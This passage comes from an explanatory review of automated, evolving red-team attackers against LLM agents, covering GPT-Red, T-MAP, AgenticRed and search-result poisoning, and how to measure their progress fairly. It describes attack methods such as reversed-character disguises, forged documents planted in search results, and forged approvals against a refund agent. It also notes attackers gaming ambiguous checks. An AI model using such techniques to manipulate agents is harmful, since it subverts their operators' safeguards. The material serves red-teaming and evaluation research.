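But a tool called FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters, did almost as well on its own in the first row. The 1.4-point difference on 280 test cases is too small to show that the evolved guide is better than always using FlipAttack. In a further ablation on the same target, Zhang, Liu and colleagues left out the initial measurements of each tool, and the system evolved a guide that scored 76.9%, no better than the loop without a guide. The attacker apparently gained most there from learning which tool works best,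 and a simple test of each tool had already established that. On AgentHarm with DeepSeek, where the guide beat FlipAttack by 6 points, switching between tools seems to have helped more.

The guide also worked on a different coding agent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues evolved it on Claude Code and reused it on Codex, where it raised the success rate from 80.8% to 90.5%. A guide evolved on Codex itself raised the rate to 92.8%, so the reused guide achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

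### Learning compared with retrying

An evolving attacker tries many attacks, so it should be compared with a baseline that tries equally many without learning. *T-MAP* includes such a baseline. Each method except the zero-shot baseline generated 300 prompts per environment, and the score is the share of the 64 cells whose best prompt led the agent to carry out the harm in full. The zero-shot baseline, which used one prompt per cell, scored 1.9%. Independent retries scored 10.0%, evolution without analysis of the agent's actions scored 32.5%, and T-MAP scored 57.8%. T-MAP's success therefore owes little to repetition and a good deal to learning from the agent's actions.

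Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison, giving two attackers the same number of queries. One queried the defender repeatedly and saw the result each time, while the other made independent attempts. The attacker with feedback did better, especially with many queries. Both attackers were the same frozen model with suitable instructions, not GPT-Red, so the result supports using feedback within an attack but doesn't show what self-play training adds.

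Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten held-out data-theft tasks, giving both the same software. GPT-Red's training started from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 is in effect a frozen copy of the attacker. Each attacker had three independent runs. The two made similar progress on easy tasks for the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the design separates the benefit of training from the benefit of more computation.

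The gain also depends on which part of the attacker's budget increases. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, varied the number of conversational turns and the number of times the attacker could improve each message. Extra turns raised the success rate more than extra improvements did.

### New targets and human rivals

*AgenticRed* evolved its attack programs against small open models and then ran them unchanged on commercial ones. The program that was evolved against Llama 2 7B succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1, 88% to GPT-5.2, 60% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% to Claude Haiku 4.5. The program could still query each new target during the attack, so these rates come from rerunning the attacker, not from replaying old prompts. The success rates for older methods come from another paper, so the budgets may not have matched.

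A program evolved against Qwen3-8B transferred less well than the one evolved against Llama, with an average success rate of 70% over seven commercial models compared with 85%, but it needed only 49 queries per success instead of 324. The difference in queries was much larger on Haiku 4.5, where the Qwen program succeeded 44% of the time at 53 queries per success and the Llama program 48% of the time at 736. The Qwen program is therefore better for almost all attackers except those with unlimited access, who would do better with the Llama program.

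GPT-Red's main comparison with human attackers used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The goals and environments differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack per scenario without access to the defender. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did best of all. Since an ordinary model matched the competitors at the first attempt, beating them is weaker evidence of skill than it may seem. A comparison that gave people and GPT-Red equal hours or equal numbers of queries would measure skill better. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

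GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which were to change a price, order a new item for resale at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

### When both sides change

If the retailer improves its checks while an attacker learns, the success rate reflects both changes. It may stay at 50% for months while both sides get much better, or fall while the attacker improves if the retailer improves faster. The same attacker, GPT-Red, had less success against successive OpenAI models, and its success rate fell below 4% on GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate shows resistance to a familiar attacker, and an unfamiliar one could succeed more often.

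An attacker's success rate can also rise because it has learned to exploit ambiguous rules, which does not make it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often did this. In one training task, the defender was not allowed to output certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program marked the reply as a violation.

Biologists call this situation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied how to measure progress in simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved together. Success against current opponents doesn't measure progress, because the opponents are also changing, so Cliff and Miller proposed testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors.

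A cross-play matrix extends this idea by testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. Here are two invented matrices for the refund system, where A1 and D1 are the first versions. In the first, both sides make progress:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| A2 | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| A3 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

In the second, they go round in circles:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
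|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| A2 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| A3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |

In both matrices, an attacker tested only against the current defender would score 50% every time. Reading down a column keeps the defender fixed and shows whether the attacker has improved. Reading across a row keeps the attacker fixed and shows whether the defender has improved. In the second matrix, A3 no longer beats D1, and D3 has dropped a check that used to stop A1. This could happen if the attacker switched from forged approvals to false case notes, and the retailer started verifying notes but stopped verifying approvals. The attacker could then return to forged approvals and restart the cycle.

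Wallace and colleagues published a matrix of this kind. Later attackers were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, which is strong evidence against forgetting and cycling in that run. The matrix comes from a smaller controlled experiment on conflicts between instructions, not from the full training of GPT-Red. All its defenders came from the same training run, so an attacker could improve against all of them by learning to exploit a shared weakness. Including a few outside defenders would test for this. Attackers trained against a fixed defender got better at beating it but worse against held-out defenders.

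### Recovery after the defender learns

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, measured what happens when a defender learns about an attack. Their attacker plants one forged document in the results that a search agent reads. In each of three rounds, the attacker evolves new strategies, and then the defender receives a description of them in its instructions. These are averages over five models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches:

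| Stage | Correct answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | |
| Round 1, new strategies | 27% | 22% |
| Round 1, defender informed | 40% | 11% |
| Round 2, new strategies | 37% | 12% |
| Round 2, defender informed | 42% | 12% |
| Round 3, new strategies | 38% | 12% |
| Round 3, defender informed | 40% | 13% |

The attacker regained about 14% of its lost success rate in round 2, or 21% of its lost damage to the agent's accuracy, using the recovery measure defined above. Most of the lost damage was on one model, GLM-5.1, whose accuracy rose from 30% to 82% once it was warned about the attacker's strategies. New strategies brought it down only to 78%. The attacker had little to regain against the other four models, because the warnings had raised their average accuracy only from 26% to 30%.

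The success rate in the table counts cases in which the agent adopts the false claim. In many other cases, the attack left the agent unable to reach an answer, and Wang, Liu and colleagues count these separately. AuthChain, a fixed attack, had a success rate of 44%, higher than the evolved attack in round 1, but it left 49% of the answers correct. Whether the evolved attack beat the fixed one therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to plant a false answer or only prevent a correct one.

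Retraining may help an attacker recover much more than new written strategies do. Yin and colleagues' attacker, for instance, went from 14% to 62% success on a new model after further training on that model. The defender of a multi-agent system can also change it in ways that aren't possible with a single agent, such as adding a second policy checker or routing large refunds through a different agent. Researchers could make one such change halfway through a test and plot how many runs the attacker needs to regain half of its lost success.

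### Variety

A company that patches one attack wants to know how many others remain. Researchers can measure variety in the wording of attacks, in their meaning or in the actions they cause. For agents, variety in actions matters most, because fifty differently worded emails may all exploit the same missing check.

*T-MAP* reports all three. Overlap in wording was 0.25 (lower means more varied), compared with 0.45 for ordinary evolution. Similarity in meaning was 0.47, compared with 0.52 for all the rival methods. T-MAP also found an average of 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that led to full success in each environment, compared with 6.0 for independent retries.

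The last comparison partly reflects the number of successes. If the counts refer to the 64 prompts in each final archive, as the published rates suggest, T-MAP had 37 successes per environment and independent retries had 6.4. About 59% of T-MAP's successes used a distinct sequence, compared with 94% for the retries. Repeats become more likely as successes accumulate, so the lower percentage doesn't show that T-MAP is less varied. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species counts from large and small samples. They use rarefaction, which means drawing random samples of equal size and counting the species in each. Researchers could similarly draw six successes from each method and count the distinct sequences.

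Evolution can also reduce variety. The programs that *AgenticRed* evolved against Llama 2 used attack templates in all ten generations and a technique for suppressing refusals in eight. The paper attributes this partly to the designing model's knowledge of the same published research. A separate version, which rewards programs for successful prompts that differ in meaning from earlier successes, kept finding new ones. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against one defender settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped. When one attacker trained against nine, the attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

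### The best of 50 candidates

Evolution selects the candidates with the highest scores, and a high score may be luck. Suppose a researcher generates 50 versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tests each on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points. The highest of 50 independent scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate:

30% + 2.25 × 6.5 points ≈ 45%.

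The winner appears to be 50% better than the original attack, although nothing has improved. With 500 tasks per candidate, its expected score would still be about 35%. The bias is smaller if the candidates succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, because their scores then differ less. The bias disappears if the researcher tests the winner on new tasks, where its expected score is 30%.

*AgenticRed* picks the best of three programs by testing them on only 16 requests. If all three had a true success rate of 50%, the winner would score about 61% on average in that test. The paper's main results avoid this bias because they come from testing the final program on held-out requests, but a selection test this small must often pick the wrong program.

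If a method replaces an attack only when a new one scores higher, its validation score can never fall. RedEvoAgent starts with an empty guide and tries four candidates in turn. If all five were equally good, there would still be about an 80% chance that at least one candidate scored higher than the empty guide, because the empty guide would have only a one-in-five chance of scoring best. A rising validation score is therefore not evidence of improvement.

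A result from Zhang, Liu and colleagues illustrates the danger. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, the system accepted a new guide in the fourth round because its validation score rose from 18.5 to 28.1, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. They suggest that the new guide relied too heavily on two tools, which happened to suit the validation cases. There were only 20 validation cases, so chance may also have contributed. They still reported the lower test score as the main result, which was right because going back to the earlier guide after seeing the test scores would have introduced selection bias into the test.

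### Controls for a claim of evolution

A fresh test set can show whether the winner scored well by luck, but not whether evolution found it more efficiently than random search would have. Testing that requires a random search with the same number of evaluations. *AgenticRed* wrote 30 programs in ten generations, so its control would be 30 programs written independently from the same starting archive, with the same selection and the same final test. The paper instead reports a version that wrote one program per generation, whose best score was 6% lower. That version had only a third as many candidates, so the difference could come from the number of programs or from the selection.

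Evaluators should run a frozen copy of the original attacker alongside the evolving one at every stage, with the same number of attempts for each. If both success rates rise, the defender has probably become weaker. If the frozen copy's success rate falls from 50% to 20% while the evolving attacker's stays at 50%, the evolving attacker has improved by 30 percentage points against the current defender.

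Researchers also need to repeat the whole evolutionary search in several independent runs. *AgenticRed* tested its final programs with three random seeds, which shows how consistent those programs are but not whether a second search would find equally good ones. The search is sensitive to its starting conditions. It failed to improve after the second generation when it began with a weaker archive, and it struggled when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer. Repeating the full training of GPT-Red would be extremely expensive, but researchers can repeat smaller versions of it and report how much the results vary.

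For the refund system, testing four saved attackers against four saved defenders, with 100 fresh refunds in each cell of the matrix, would take 1,600 runs. Running the evolution three times independently would bring the total to 4,800, not counting training. A saved defender has to include everything that can change, such as the agents' instructions, their models, the topology and the contents of the shared case file. Each defender should also process a set of legitimate refunds, to check that it hasn't learned to refuse everything.
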